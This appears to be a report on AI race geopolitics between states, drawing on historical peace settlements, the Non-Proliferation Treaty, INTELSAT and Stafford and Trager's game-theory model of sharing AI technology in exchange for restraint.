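Downes and O'Rourke (2018), in *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about regime change. They analysed all successful overt regime changes of the past 200 years and all American attempts at covert ones during the Cold War. Pairs of states in which one had overthrown the other's government were just as likely to fight in the next ten years as pairs without a regime change, and more likely if the intervening state had installed a dictator. Downes and O'Rourke explain that leaders installed by foreigners have to please both their sponsor and their own citizens. They risk revolt at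 home if they please the sponsor, and the sponsor may try to remove them if they turn against it.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Lo and colleagues compared regime change with other ways of ending a war, whereas Downes and O'Rourke looked at overthrown governments of every kind. After a total defeat, a new government may keep the peace mainly because it has inherited no effective army.

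Imposing a government on the losing state can also lead to civil war. Reiter, who co-wrote *Ensuring Peace*, reported in E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* that civil war becomes eight times more likely when a war between states ends with a foreign-imposed government. The figure comes from a study of civil wars since 1920. Fighting can wreck the state's administration, and a victor that dismisses the army and civil service removes the people who could have restored order.

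Research on civil wars points the same way as research on wars between states, but not very firmly. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, reports that wars ending in a negotiated settlement are twice as likely to restart as those ending in victory. Of the wars that governments won, 17 per cent recurred, compared with 6 per cent of those that rebels won. DFID's *Analysis of Post Conflict Stabilization*, a report for Britain's former development ministry, also found that victories outlast settlements, but gave the advantage to government victories. It added that the duration of peace is hard to explain. The German research institute IDOS (2015) considers the case for peace by victory weaker than its supporters claim, and says the most successful settlements addressed the causes of the conflict and involved many of the groups affected.

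### France after 1815

The allies who defeated Napoleon first offered France mild terms. Their 1814 treaty let it keep some of the territory its revolutionary armies had conquered. In February 1815 Napoleon escaped from exile, and was ruling France again within weeks. After beating him at Waterloo, the allies cut France back to its 1790 borders and demanded 700 million francs. They also stationed 150,000 soldiers in the north-east, at French expense, for up to five years. Hinrichsen (2023), in *Napoleonic Wars Reparations*, puts the total bill at just under two billion francs, about a quarter of French output in 1815 and almost three times the government's revenue in 1816.

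Prussia wanted harsher terms, under which France would lose Alsace and Lorraine and pay an indemnity of 1.2 billion francs. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, held out for less because he did not want to turn the French against their restored king.

The Duke of Wellington commanded the occupation of France, with 30,000 soldiers from each of the four main victors (Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria) and another 30,000 from smaller states. No single ally could easily exploit the occupation for itself. In *Guaranteeing Security*, from Securing Europe, Fighting its Enemies, the historian Christine Haynes credits the occupation's success to clear goals, strict discipline and respect for French sovereignty, including in policing and customs. French civilians still suffered murders and rapes, and the allied ambassadors pushed the king to dissolve a parliament they thought too extreme.

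France had good reason to comply because payment was a condition for ending the occupation. By 1818 it had convinced the allies that it was stable and solvent, and they withdrew their troops two years early. They also admitted France to the congresses where the great powers managed European affairs. France did not fight any of the four victors until 1854, when it joined Britain against Russia. In 1859 it went to war with Austria, and the next year it annexed Savoy, which it had lost in 1815.

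Generosity alone cannot explain those four decades. France was exhausted after more than twenty years of war, and the four victors had renewed their alliance against it. But France had been exhausted in 1814 too. The big changes in 1815 were an occupying army in France and a way for France to end the occupation.

### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles took about an eighth of Germany's European territory and all its colonies. It limited the army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and kept German troops out of the Rhineland, which borders France. In 1921 the victors set reparations at 132 billion gold marks, although they had little hope of collecting most of it.

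The countries that were supposed to enforce these terms soon stopped acting together. The US Senate rejected the treaty, and American and British promises to defend France lapsed. When Germany fell behind on its deliveries in 1923, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, its industrial centre, without British support. Allied arms inspectors left in 1927, and the last occupying troops left in 1930, five years early.

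Germany gained something from cooperating. It joined the League of Nations in 1926, and the victors twice reduced its reparations before practically abandoning them in 1932. Meanwhile, the German army trained secretly with tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union. Hitler openly broke the limits on the army in 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936. France and Britain protested but did not use force.

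Many have blamed the harshness of the Treaty of Versailles. John Maynard Keynes, who had resigned from the British delegation, argued in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) that its economic demands would ruin Germany and endanger the rest of Europe. Later critics argued that the treaty also discredited the democratic German politicians who signed it and gave Hitler a grievance that most Germans shared.

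Others have blamed weak enforcement. Étienne Mantoux's *The Carthaginian Peace* argued against Keynes that Germany could have paid the reparations, since it later spent much more on rearmament. On this view the military limits were sound, and France and Britain could have prevented a larger war by upholding them while Germany was still weak.

The timing favours the second explanation. Germany broke the main military limits openly after the victors had given up most of the reparations, when it had less to complain about but also less to fear. Yet harshness may be part of the reason enforcement failed. A harsh settlement needs enforcers who still believe in it years later, and many people in Britain soon came to think the treaty unjust and saw no reason to fight for it.

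### Germany and Japan after 1945

The terms of 1945 were far harsher at first. Germany and Japan surrendered unconditionally, and the victors disbanded their armies, tried their leaders and took control of their governments. Germany lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory, and the victors divided the rest. Japan lost its empire and adopted a constitution that renounced war.

The United States enforced the terms in Japan, and in Germany it shared the task with the Soviet Union, Britain and France. American troops stayed after the occupations ended. By then West Germany and Japan had much to lose by breaking away, including access to American markets and protection from the Soviet Union. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and became an ally of the states that had occupied it. Neither country has since tried to overturn the settlement by force.

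In East Germany, by contrast, the Soviet Union imposed a communist government, which collapsed in 1989 once Soviet leaders were no longer willing to use force to save it. This fits Lo and colleagues' finding that the benefits of installing a puppet fade, though a single case is weak evidence.

After the Second World War, West Germany and Japan were at first too weak to challenge the peace settlement and later became fairly satisfied with it. It is hard to know how much their weakness or their satisfaction contributed to the lasting peace, since fear of the Soviet Union also gave the victors and the losers a reason to cooperate. Statistical studies may not help, because the standard list of independent states drops Germany and Japan after their defeat, so tests that rely on it can leave out the most famous examples of a settlement that lasted.

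| Settlement | Main terms | Who enforced them | What the loser gained by complying | When it broke away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1815 | Lost territory, an indemnity, up to five years of occupation | Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria together | Early withdrawal; a place among the great powers | 1859–60, when it fought Austria and took back Savoy |
| Germany, 1919 | Lost territory, reparations, limits on its forces | Mainly France, with unreliable British support | Lower payments; a seat in the League | Secretly in the 1920s, openly from 1935 |
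| West Germany and Japan, from 1945 | Total disarmament, occupation, new governments | Mainly the United States | Aid, trade, military protection | Has not done so |

Whether concessions follow compliance or resistance also matters. France won its concessions by complying while a foreign army on its soil could still punish it. Germany won several of its concessions after it had stopped paying or said it could not pay, so its leaders could reasonably conclude that resistance worked.

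### Harsh terms in an AI agreement

An AI agreement can be harsh on lagging states even when its terms apply equally to every member. A cap on training compute, for example, might favour the leader, which would keep the models it had trained before the cap took effect. A lagging state could no longer catch up through one very large training run. If the leader also had better algorithms, it would get more from every run the cap allowed. The naval treaties between the world wars openly fixed Japan's inferior position as a ratio of warships, and a compute cap could have a similar effect without stating any country's rank.

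The United States already denies chips to some countries through export controls, and a treaty could make this permanent by allowing the leader to keep building data centres while others stopped. This would weaken a lagging state much as the limit on its army weakened Prussia, but chips also run hospitals, banks and factories. The loser would give up economic growth along with military power, so the terms would be harsher than a ban on tanks.

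Inspection could be unequal too. A leader might demand entry to every large data centre in a lagging state while exempting its own military sites or its companies' unreleased models. The lagging state would have to reveal its secrets and still not know how far the leader had progressed. Germany tolerated foreign inspectors in the 1920s because it had lost the First World War, and it still hid a good deal from them.

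A leading state could also offer access to its models that it could later revoke. Businesses in the lagging state would benefit, but they would come to depend on a service that a rival government could cut off during a dispute. This access raises the value of staying in an agreement and weakens the lagging state's position if it leaves. Its officials may see the weaker position more clearly than the added value.

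The leader could easily impose lower status on a lagging state, but doing so might cause the leader serious problems later. A state with no vote on when to raise the cap, or on what counts as a violation, would have no way to correct unfair terms except by breaking them. France received a seat among the great powers little more than three years after Waterloo. Chinese state-linked commentary on the November talks has already called for a larger Chinese role in AI discussions, so Beijing is unlikely to treat lower status as a minor point.

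### Where the comparison with war fails

The states defeated in 1815 and 1945 accepted bad terms because the alternative was more fighting that they could not win. A state that loses an AI race still has its army, factories and scientists, so it can refuse to sign. The leader would have to threaten something worse than the terms, and a trade ban or a loss of access to chips may not be enough, especially if the lagging state already faces both.

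The leader also could not occupy China, replace its government or station soldiers outside its data centres. The victors kept control by such means in 1815 and 1945. Lo and colleagues' strongest result concerns victors that changed the loser's regime, which nobody could do to a nuclear power at an acceptable risk. Nuclear weapons would make a second war extremely destructive for the losing side, which should help a settlement to last. But they make enforcement equally dangerous for the leader, and a harsh settlement depends much more on enforcement than a generous one does.

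A state also gives up less by cheating on an AI agreement than by going to war. The earlier terms left the loser 10 and held until its chance of winning rose above 25 per cent, assuming that it would give up 15 by reopening the matter. If it would give up only 2 by running a secret training project, the settlement fails once the project has more than a 12 per cent chance of success. The statistical studies count new military disputes, so they would miss most cheating of this kind, just as they miss Germany's training of tank crews in the Soviet Union.

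The most serious difference is timing. Studies of settlements measure outcomes only from the end of the conflict, so they cannot show how the prospect of harsh terms affected states beforehand. In an AI race, the lagging state has to decide whether to cooperate while it still has other options. A leading state that promises to impose strict controls after winning might be right that the controls would last, but the promise would also give its rivals a reason to cheat, sabotage or attack while they still could.

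The comparison would be closer if AI gave one state a decisive strategic advantage. That state might then be able to disarm a rival more completely than any occupying army could, and watch it more closely afterwards. A settlement on those terms could last a very long time. Whether AI could give a state that much power is disputed.

The choice between harsh and generous terms is already closer when the losing side has no nuclear weapons. The United States can restrict chips bound for Malaysia or Brazil with little fear of retaliation, and neither country can quickly build a substitute, so imposed terms might hold for years. Their main weakness is that these countries can find another supplier, and China would like to become one.

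### The case for denying rivals AI

Some American officials would rather keep rivals weak than try to satisfy them. Bessent, for example, argues that an American lead is the best defence against Chinese models. A White House framework from March 2026 refers to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance" (quoted in Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

There is a serious case for denying the losing side advanced chips. Outsiders can measure a rival's stock of chips better than its satisfaction with the terms, and a chip shortage does not disappear when a new leader takes office. Only a few companies make the best chips, so the leading state could disable a rival without occupying it. Denial might also make the race safer, since a lagging state with little chance of winning has less reason to attack or to deploy a dangerous system. History offers some support,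 since imposed settlements have outlasted negotiated ones and Germany broke the 1919 limits on its military when nobody would enforce them.

But denial has these effects only if it is severe and takes hold quickly. A rival that is slightly short of chips may still be strong enough to gamble, and the shortage gives it more reason to. Despite years of export controls, Chinese models are only about seven months behind by Finke's estimate, and the controls have given Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. Tighter controls could widen the gap, but the danger would be greatest while they were taking effect.

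Denying China chips also reduces the leader's bargaining power. A government can threaten to withhold chips only while it is supplying them or offering to. Once China has no supply to lose, the threat gives it no reason to keep an agreement. China could also retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025. And denial works only if other suppliers cooperate. If the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments came to see the policy as unfair, or merely expensive, they could gradually stop enforcing it, as Britain did with the Treaty of Versailles.

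Ferguson instead compares the present race with the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and calls for a rapid move to détente based on AI arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union later signed limits on nuclear weapons although neither had defeated the other, so the terms had to be acceptable to both. Their situation is closer to that of the United States and China today than the settlements of 1815, 1919 or 1945 are. It is not an exact match, because the two superpowers could already destroy each other and a few more missiles would not have changed that. If a few more months of AI progress could change the balance between the United States and China, the leader would have more to gain from holding out for harsh terms, and China would have less time to refuse them.

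## Sharing technology and benefits in return for restraint

A lagging state that nobody has defeated will want something in return for holding back. Money is the simplest thing to offer, but it may not work in an AI race. If the leader pays a lump sum, the lagging state can take it and continue its research, because no court can make it stop or return the money. Yearly payments avoid that problem because the leader can cancel them. But the leader keeps advancing while the lagging state holds back. After some years the lagging state could no longer catch up even if it tried, so the leader would have no reason to keep paying.

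The lagging state can foresee this at the start. Suppose the leader moves one step further ahead each year, and a rival five steps behind would give up racing anyway. The payments will stop when the gap reaches five. At four steps behind, the rival knows it is about to lose them, so it resumes its research while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and sees little point in paying when the gap is three. The rival expects that too, and the same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the deal fails in the first year. This is the same commitment problem as in the ten-year example.

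### Stafford and Trager's model

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine whether a leading state could share technology with lagging states in return for restraint. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and checks that they are not using it to build weapons.

In the model, two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries. The leader starts at least one discovery ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and produces a discovery with probability ν. Research also has a probability φ of causing a failure, such as an accident with effects across borders, which lowers each state's payoff by λ.

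The race ends when one state reaches transformative AI. Neither state knows how much knowledge this requires, and each new discovery at the frontier has probability θ of being the decisive one. After the race ends, the winner gains τ in every period and the other state loses κ.

Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A discovery is worth α/2 per period to each state if both have it, and α to the leader if only the leader has it. At the end of each period, the leader can share some of its knowledge with the other state. This knowledge carries no risk of failure for the recipient because the leader has already tested it.

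Without an agreement, the two states race until one of them wins or the lagging state falls so far behind that it gives up. Under the agreement, the lagging state does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the lagging state an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps only the final breakthrough to itself. If the leader skips a transfer or the lagging state does any research, both go back to racing permanently.

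Both states can gain from this. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first and no longer has to fear failures caused by its rival's research. The lagging state's knowledge grows as fast, on average, as it would through its own research, and at no cost. Because the gap never widens, the lagging state could resume the race next year with the same chance of winning as it has now, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Payments of money would not protect the lagging state in this way, because its threat to resume the race weakens as the leader pulls away.

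Payments work in some versions of the model. If discoveries are rare, the leader takes so long to build a lead that can't be closed that the lagging state would rather keep collecting payments than break the agreement. In some cases only payments work. Sharing technology works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

### How large the gap can be

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, an ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, research succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and one frontier discovery in ten is transformative. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period. Whether the two states can agree depends on how far apart they start.

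| Gap in discoveries | Leader | Lagging state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would share | Would rather race | Race |
| 2 | Would share | Would hold back | Agreement |
| 3 or more | Would rather stop sharing | Would hold back if the leader shared | Race |

A state one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. Once the gap reaches three discoveries, the leader is likely enough to win that it would rather keep its discoveries than share them. Handing one over would reduce its payoff by 0.45 per period, because it would have to split the benefit, while failures caused by its rival's research would reduce it by an average of only 0.25. So in this example the leader shares only while it is also worried about losing.

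The leading state also cannot wait for the lagging state to give up. One more discovery would add 0.45 to the lagging state's payoff in every later period, which is worth about 8.6 today at the model's discount rate. A 40 per cent chance of that is worth about 3.4, while a period of research lowers the state's payoff by 1.25, including the failures it inflicts on itself. The lagging state would therefore keep researching however far behind it was.

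Higher stakes can make an agreement easier to reach. If losing the race lowers a state's payoff by only 1 per period instead of 4, then whatever the gap between the two states, the lagging state would accept the bargain but the leader would refuse it because it has too little to fear from losing.

Whether an agreement is possible also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If it is low, a state that is far enough behind drops out of the race even when the leader shares nothing. If it is higher but failures would be very harmful, the leader may share with a rival that is far behind just to prevent accidents. If it is too high, no agreement is possible, however large the gap between them. This is discouraging for AI agreements, because AI already earns its developers a lot of money.

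Nobody can convert a seven-month lead into a number of discoveries, so the model cannot show whether the United States and China are the right distance apart. But it does suggest that if export controls meant to get China to negotiate work, they may remove America's reason to share before they persuade China to stop.

Such a bargain should also be easier to reach early. In the example, the agreement lasts 25 periods on average before the leader makes the final breakthrough. If half of frontier discoveries were transformative instead of one in ten, the agreement would last only five periods on average, and the lagging state would have little time to benefit.

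### Cheating on a sharing agreement

Stafford and Trager also consider cases where one side cannot see what the other is doing. In one, the lagging state can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology, but it cannot openly use its discoveries, and a failure would expose it. Sometimes the lagging state would gain by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, refuses to share. But if transformative AI is a long way off or failures are likely, the lagging state does better by honouring the deal. For some parameter values, this would hold even if cheating could not be detected, because the lagging state would rather have free technology than pay for its own research.

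In another version, the lagging state cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one older discovery on fixed dates. A run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing to hand over. The lagging state cannot tell this from cheating, so the agreement collapses. Stafford and Trager still find cases where both sides would sign, as long as few discoveries are likely to be transformative.

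These results show that a sharing agreement can survive without complete monitoring, but not how often it would. Each version also leaves only one side uncertain about the other, whereas the United States and China would both have doubts about what the other was hiding.

A more serious problem is that the lagging state has to concede the race. It receives a stream of useful technology until the leader reaches transformative AI, then loses κ in every later period. A government that expected to be at the leader's mercy would consider that loss very large and might refuse any such bargain. Stafford and Trager leave out limits on what the winner may do after its victory. Credible limits would make the lagging state more willing to accept a bargain without reducing the leader's fear of losing.

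The model also assumes that a state can stop its research for years and then resume at full speed. In practice, its best engineers would probably leave for countries where they could still work. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement might let the lagging state continue research in related areas, which would help it keep a workforce that could return to the race. That research would also make cheating easier to hide.

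A lagging state may be able to take some of what the leader is offering without agreeing to restraint. If Chinese companies can learn enough by distilling American models, Beijing will not give up much in return for a promise to share.

### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known attempt at such a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology and committed its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. Five countries could keep the weapons they already had, but all members promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

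The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted a treaty that only stopped the spread of weapons. Many other governments objected to a permanent division between countries that had the bomb and countries that did not. The superpowers started revising their draft in the second half of 1967 and added guarantees of help with civilian nuclear technology. The UN General Assembly approved it the next June. Stafford and Trager think the size of the gap mattered here too, because several countries were close enough to a bomb that the superpowers had to offer them something, but most were far enough away to accept the offer.

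Stafford and Trager cite Dane Swango, who disputes this reading of the history. He argues that the United States was not committed in 1968 to helping the countries that signed, and was willing to help some that did not.

About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Of those nine, only North Korea had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, and it later withdrew. It is unclear how much of this restraint is due to the treaty, because many members never wanted a bomb and others relied on the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. The American think tank CSIS reports that statistical studies of whether the treaty reduces proliferation have reached different results.

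Civilian nuclear help also made weapons easier to build. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor had this effect. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

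Some of these countries may have asked for reactors because they already wanted a bomb, in which case the help had less effect than it seems to have had. India never joined the NPT, and Fuhrmann's study, as Stafford and Trager point out, also found that joining made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's test, most major suppliers began to require their customers to join non-proliferation agreements. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whom Stafford and Trager also cite, found that the prospect of help had persuaded some states to join the NPT.

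Fuhrmann's finding complicates any attempt to copy the bargain, because the knowledge that lets a country build weapons also protects it if its supplier breaks the deal. A recipient given only harmless technology could not credibly threaten to resume racing if the leader broke the deal, but sharing more would strengthen a possible rival.

Nuclear weapons may also be easier to bargain over than AI. The political scientist William Spaniel argues in a book on nuclear negotiations that rivals can make credible concessions to persuade a rising state not to build a bomb. A country that can build a bomb this year can probably still build one in ten years, so its rivals have a lasting reason to keep their side of the deal. AI keeps advancing, so a state that stops work for ten years may never catch up.

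The disarmament promise has caused lasting resentment. The nuclear powers cut their arsenals substantially after the Cold War, but none of the five has given them up. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the NPT as already under stress, with China expanding its arsenal and the nuclear powers increasingly hostile to one another. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Most of those countries have stayed in the NPT, so the broken promise has not ended the bargain. But it will make them wary of any AI treaty that lets the leader keep its advantage now and only promises to share control later.

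Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear power. A power reactor is useful without being a weapon, and inspectors can look for the extra steps that turn nuclear fuel into bomb material. A general-purpose AI model can write software for both a hospital and a military cyber unit. An agreement could still withhold the most dangerous capabilities, but Dennis, Manning and colleagues warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that this may be hard to do and may leave little of value to share.

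The NPT is a better guide to what middle powers might accept than to what China would. Many middle powers gave up the bomb while an ally's nuclear weapons protected them, but China has no ally that could protect it from American AI.

### What different benefits do to the recipient

Dennis and colleagues divide AI benefits into the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the income. Sharing any of these can make the recipient less willing to defect from an agreement, but also better able to do so.

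| Benefit | Wish to defect | Capacity to defect | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online access to models | Falls while the service is good; rises if the recipient fears a cut-off | Rises a little, mainly through distillation | Yes, immediately |
| Rented computing power | Falls while supply continues | Rises, though the provider can watch its use | Yes |
| Chips delivered to the recipient | Falls until the chips arrive | Rises a lot if the recipient has skilled developers | Hardly ever |
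| Knowledge of training methods | Falls while more is still to come | Rises a lot if the recipient has enough chips | No, but it can stop sharing more |
| Income | Falls if the payments are large and reliable | Rises if the money can buy chips and talent | It can stop future payments |

Online access to the leading state's models is the easiest benefit to provide. A government whose ministries and hospitals ran on those models would lose a lot by leaving the agreement, and the provider could refuse dangerous requests. But Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could wait until the recipient depended on the service and then threaten to cut it off. It could also restrict trade that would have happened anyway and offer to lift the restrictions as a benefit. Malaysia and Brazil, which now need American licences for advanced chips, may see any offer of easier access as this kind of tactic.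 A government that fears such treatment will look for another supplier or develop its own models.

Access may also be worth less than the leader thinks. Dennis and colleagues noted in early 2025 that most of the world could already use freely downloadable models near the frontier, so a leader would have to offer something clearly better. Releasing a model's weights would not work, because the leader could no longer withhold the model from a country that left the agreement.

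The effect of sharing computing power depends on who receives it. Dennis and colleagues observe that the ingredients of AI are worth little on their own. A country with few AI engineers could use a shipment of chips to run public services but would struggle to train a frontier model with them. China has engineers and good models but lacks chips. Chips are therefore what China would value most and also what would most help it break away.

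Renting out computing power would reduce this risk, because cloud providers can check what kind of work their customers are doing and cut them off during a dispute. An agreement could guarantee Chinese companies a set amount of rented American computing power, subject to inspection, which would also give them less reason to build their own chips. The November rule on data centres abroad moved American policy in the opposite direction. Even with a guarantee, Beijing would be reluctant to rely on computing power that Washington could switch off, so it would probably keep developing its own chips as insurance.

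Sharing knowledge comes closest to Stafford and Trager's bargain. They suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or release particular advances on a schedule. The recipient then always has something to lose by leaving, though it keeps whatever it has already learned. One obstacle is that the most valuable knowledge belongs to companies, which treat their training methods as trade secrets. The American government would have to pay them for it or force them to disclose it, and shareholders would dislike either option.

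Income is the most flexible benefit, so the recipient could spend it on the things the agreement is meant to limit. Promises of income also have a poor record. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to commit in advance to donating part of any extraordinarily large profits. OpenAI once limited its investors' returns and planned to pass the excess to a non-profit, but later abandoned the limit.

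Lagging states could instead be given shares in the leading companies through an international fund, which Dennis and colleagues also describe. The shares would gain value if the leader pulled ahead, which would partly insure their owners against losing. But the 40 per cent share that removed the reason to hurry in Tan's example is far more than any government or company has offered, and the leader could still seize the shares or stop the dividends.

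Sharing can also make a race worse. Dennis and colleagues point out that it may bring a lagging state close enough to the frontier to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. If the leader breaks its promise to share, countries that had planned around the benefits could also end up more vulnerable than before.

Rivalry between suppliers weakens the conditions that either can impose. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that competition between the United States and China already significantly influences how AI's benefits spread. China has made shared benefits a principle of its AI governance initiative. A middle power can use one country's offer to bargain with the other, which probably gets it better terms. But if it loses American benefits for breaking an agreement, it can turn to China. The threat of losing benefits would be much stronger if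 both countries offered them jointly and agreed to withdraw them together.

No such arrangement exists. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, note that AI governance still lacks systematic mechanisms for sharing benefits.

### INTELSAT and shared ownership

Lagging states might trust a benefit more if they owned part of what produced it. INTELSAT, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run the first global network of communications satellites, gave its members this kind of stake. The United States was several years ahead in the technology, and an American company could probably have dominated the market alone. The American government instead shared the network with its allies and developing countries, partly to win influence over them during the Cold War.

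Member countries contributed money and shared the revenue. They built and ran their own ground stations, and American and British engineers trained others to do so. This gave them a real part in the system and some skills of their own. The United States kept most control at first. Its representative, the private company Comsat, managed the network and initially owned about 61 per cent of it. Permanent agreements signed in 1971 reduced American control.

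INTELSAT's members could use its satellite network without learning how to reach orbit. The United States kept control of the launches, whose rockets used much of the same technology as long-range missiles. Cheap access to the network also made a separate national system harder to justify.

The arrangement lasted until INTELSAT became a private company in 2001, but some members resented their dependence on American rockets. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, the United States agreed only if the satellites would not compete commercially with INTELSAT. By imposing that condition and withholding its most sensitive rocket technology, the United States helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

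An AI version of INTELSAT might give members a stake in jointly owned data centres while keeping the weights of the most advanced models under central control. This would probably suit countries with no frontier programme, which could gain a vote and an income. It would appeal much less to China. The Soviet Union stayed out of INTELSAT and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. INTELSAT is good evidence that a leader can bind friendly countries by sharing ownership, but it provides very little evidence about whether this would bind a rival.

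### Safety techniques

Some knowledge is worth sharing even with a rival that offers nothing in return. An accidental nuclear explosion in the Soviet Union could have started a war, so the United States had an interest in preventing such an explosion. In the early 1960s, it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code.

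The United States has not always been willing to share safety and security technologies. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) uses interviews and archives to compare four cases. The United States shared basic technologies with the Soviet Union in 1961–63 and complex ones with Russia in 1994–2007, but it withheld complex ones from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan in 1998–2003.

Earlier explanations focused on the giver's motives, such as the worry that help with safety might look like approval of a country's nuclear weapons or encourage it to handle them more recklessly. Ding argues that the technology itself also matters. An official can explain the idea of a simple lock in a conversation, but more complex systems depend on practical knowledge that is hard to write down, so scientists from both countries have to work together closely. They need enough trust to teach each other without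 giving away secrets about the weapons.

The explanation is plausible, but with four cases that all have the same donor, we can't separate its effect from that of politics. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that China was eager to learn about nuclear science and the United States was eager to resume working with China. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. The exchanges might have ended even if the scientists had had closer relationships.

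AI safety techniques vary in the same way. A rival can run a developer's published tests for dangerous behaviour without help. Teaching a rival to judge whether a test has missed something, or to secure a data centre against theft, may require months of joint work and reveal how the teacher's own systems operate. Bessent said the November dialogue would cover methods for testing models, which could be of either sort.

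Some safety methods also make AI more capable. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop training on human feedback, which then made chatbots much more useful and profitable. Safer technology can also encourage states to take more risks, as in the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model. A leading state should therefore expect some disadvantages from sharing safety techniques, though these are probably small for simple tests and security advice.

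Safety techniques are a poor reward for compliance, because if a lagging state broke an agreement and began a secret training run, withholding them would make that run more dangerous for everyone. It makes more sense to share simple safety techniques freely and make chips, income and other knowledge the benefits a violator would lose.

The harder techniques need working relationships that take years to build and are easy to lose. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to the American nuclear-risk non-profit NTI (2026), strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from the two countries met there in July 2026 for unofficial talks.

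## How a leading state could bind itself

Stafford and Trager's bargain leaves the leading state free to do as it likes once it has won. Powerful states have sometimes accepted limits, and political scientists disagree about how effective those limits were.

### Why a winner might accept limits

A state that wins a major war gains a windfall of power. According to *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000), it can then dominate the other states, abandon them to their disputes, or build an order that they will want to keep. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them, and it does this by joining institutions that limit its own use of power.

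Suppose a leading state could use pressure to take 80 of every 100 units of yearly gains, but would use up 30 overcoming resistance, leaving it with 50. It would do better under rules that gave it only 65, as long as upholding them took less than 15. The rules might also keep favouring it after its lead had shrunk, so it would be giving up some gains now to secure others later.

Weaker states accept such an order, much as a party accepts losing an election, because their losses are limited and may be temporary. In a review of the book, Roland (2003) quotes its formula for a stable order, "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

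A promise made by one president may not bind the next. But an organisation with its own staff and voting rules takes years to build and is awkward to leave, so its members can expect it to outlast the governments that joined. Ikenberry thinks democracies can bind themselves most firmly, partly because foreigners can follow their debates and make their views heard. A wide gap in power also helps, since the leading state has more to trade away and the others have more to fear without a deal.

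The main example is the United States after 1945. At the height of its power, it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and new institutions for trade and finance. The other rich democracies kept working with it through these institutions after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ikenberry takes this as evidence that more than fear of a common enemy held them together.

### The critics' answer

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted that institutions can limit a dominant state. Glaser (2019), in *A Flawed Framework*, develops this objection. Breaking an agreement damages a state's reputation, but when the stakes are high enough, the gains can far outweigh the damage. Governments also tend to give the damage less weight because it comes later, while the gains are immediate. Weaker states most need protection in these high-stakes cases.

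Schweller's examples include President Eisenhower's refusal to support Britain and France in the Suez crisis, and President Nixon's opening to China without consulting Japan. Glaser points out that in these cases the United States ignored its allies' wishes but did not try to dominate them. A better test is how Britain and France dealt with West Germany after the Second World War. They did not trust a purely European institution to restrain West Germany once it had recovered and rearmed, and wanted American power in Europe instead.

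Glaser explains that Western Europe allied itself with a much stronger United States, even if institutions offered little protection, because it needed help against the Soviet Union and already thought American intentions were fairly benign. Neither reason would apply to China.

The theory is also less informative about rivals, because the order built after 1945 left out the Soviet Union and has never fully included China. Ikenberry does offer one case of a reassured rival. He argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO with surprisingly little resistance partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would exploit their weakness. But the Soviet Union was in a deep economic crisis by then and had few good ways to stop unification, so it is hard to know how much the institutions mattered.

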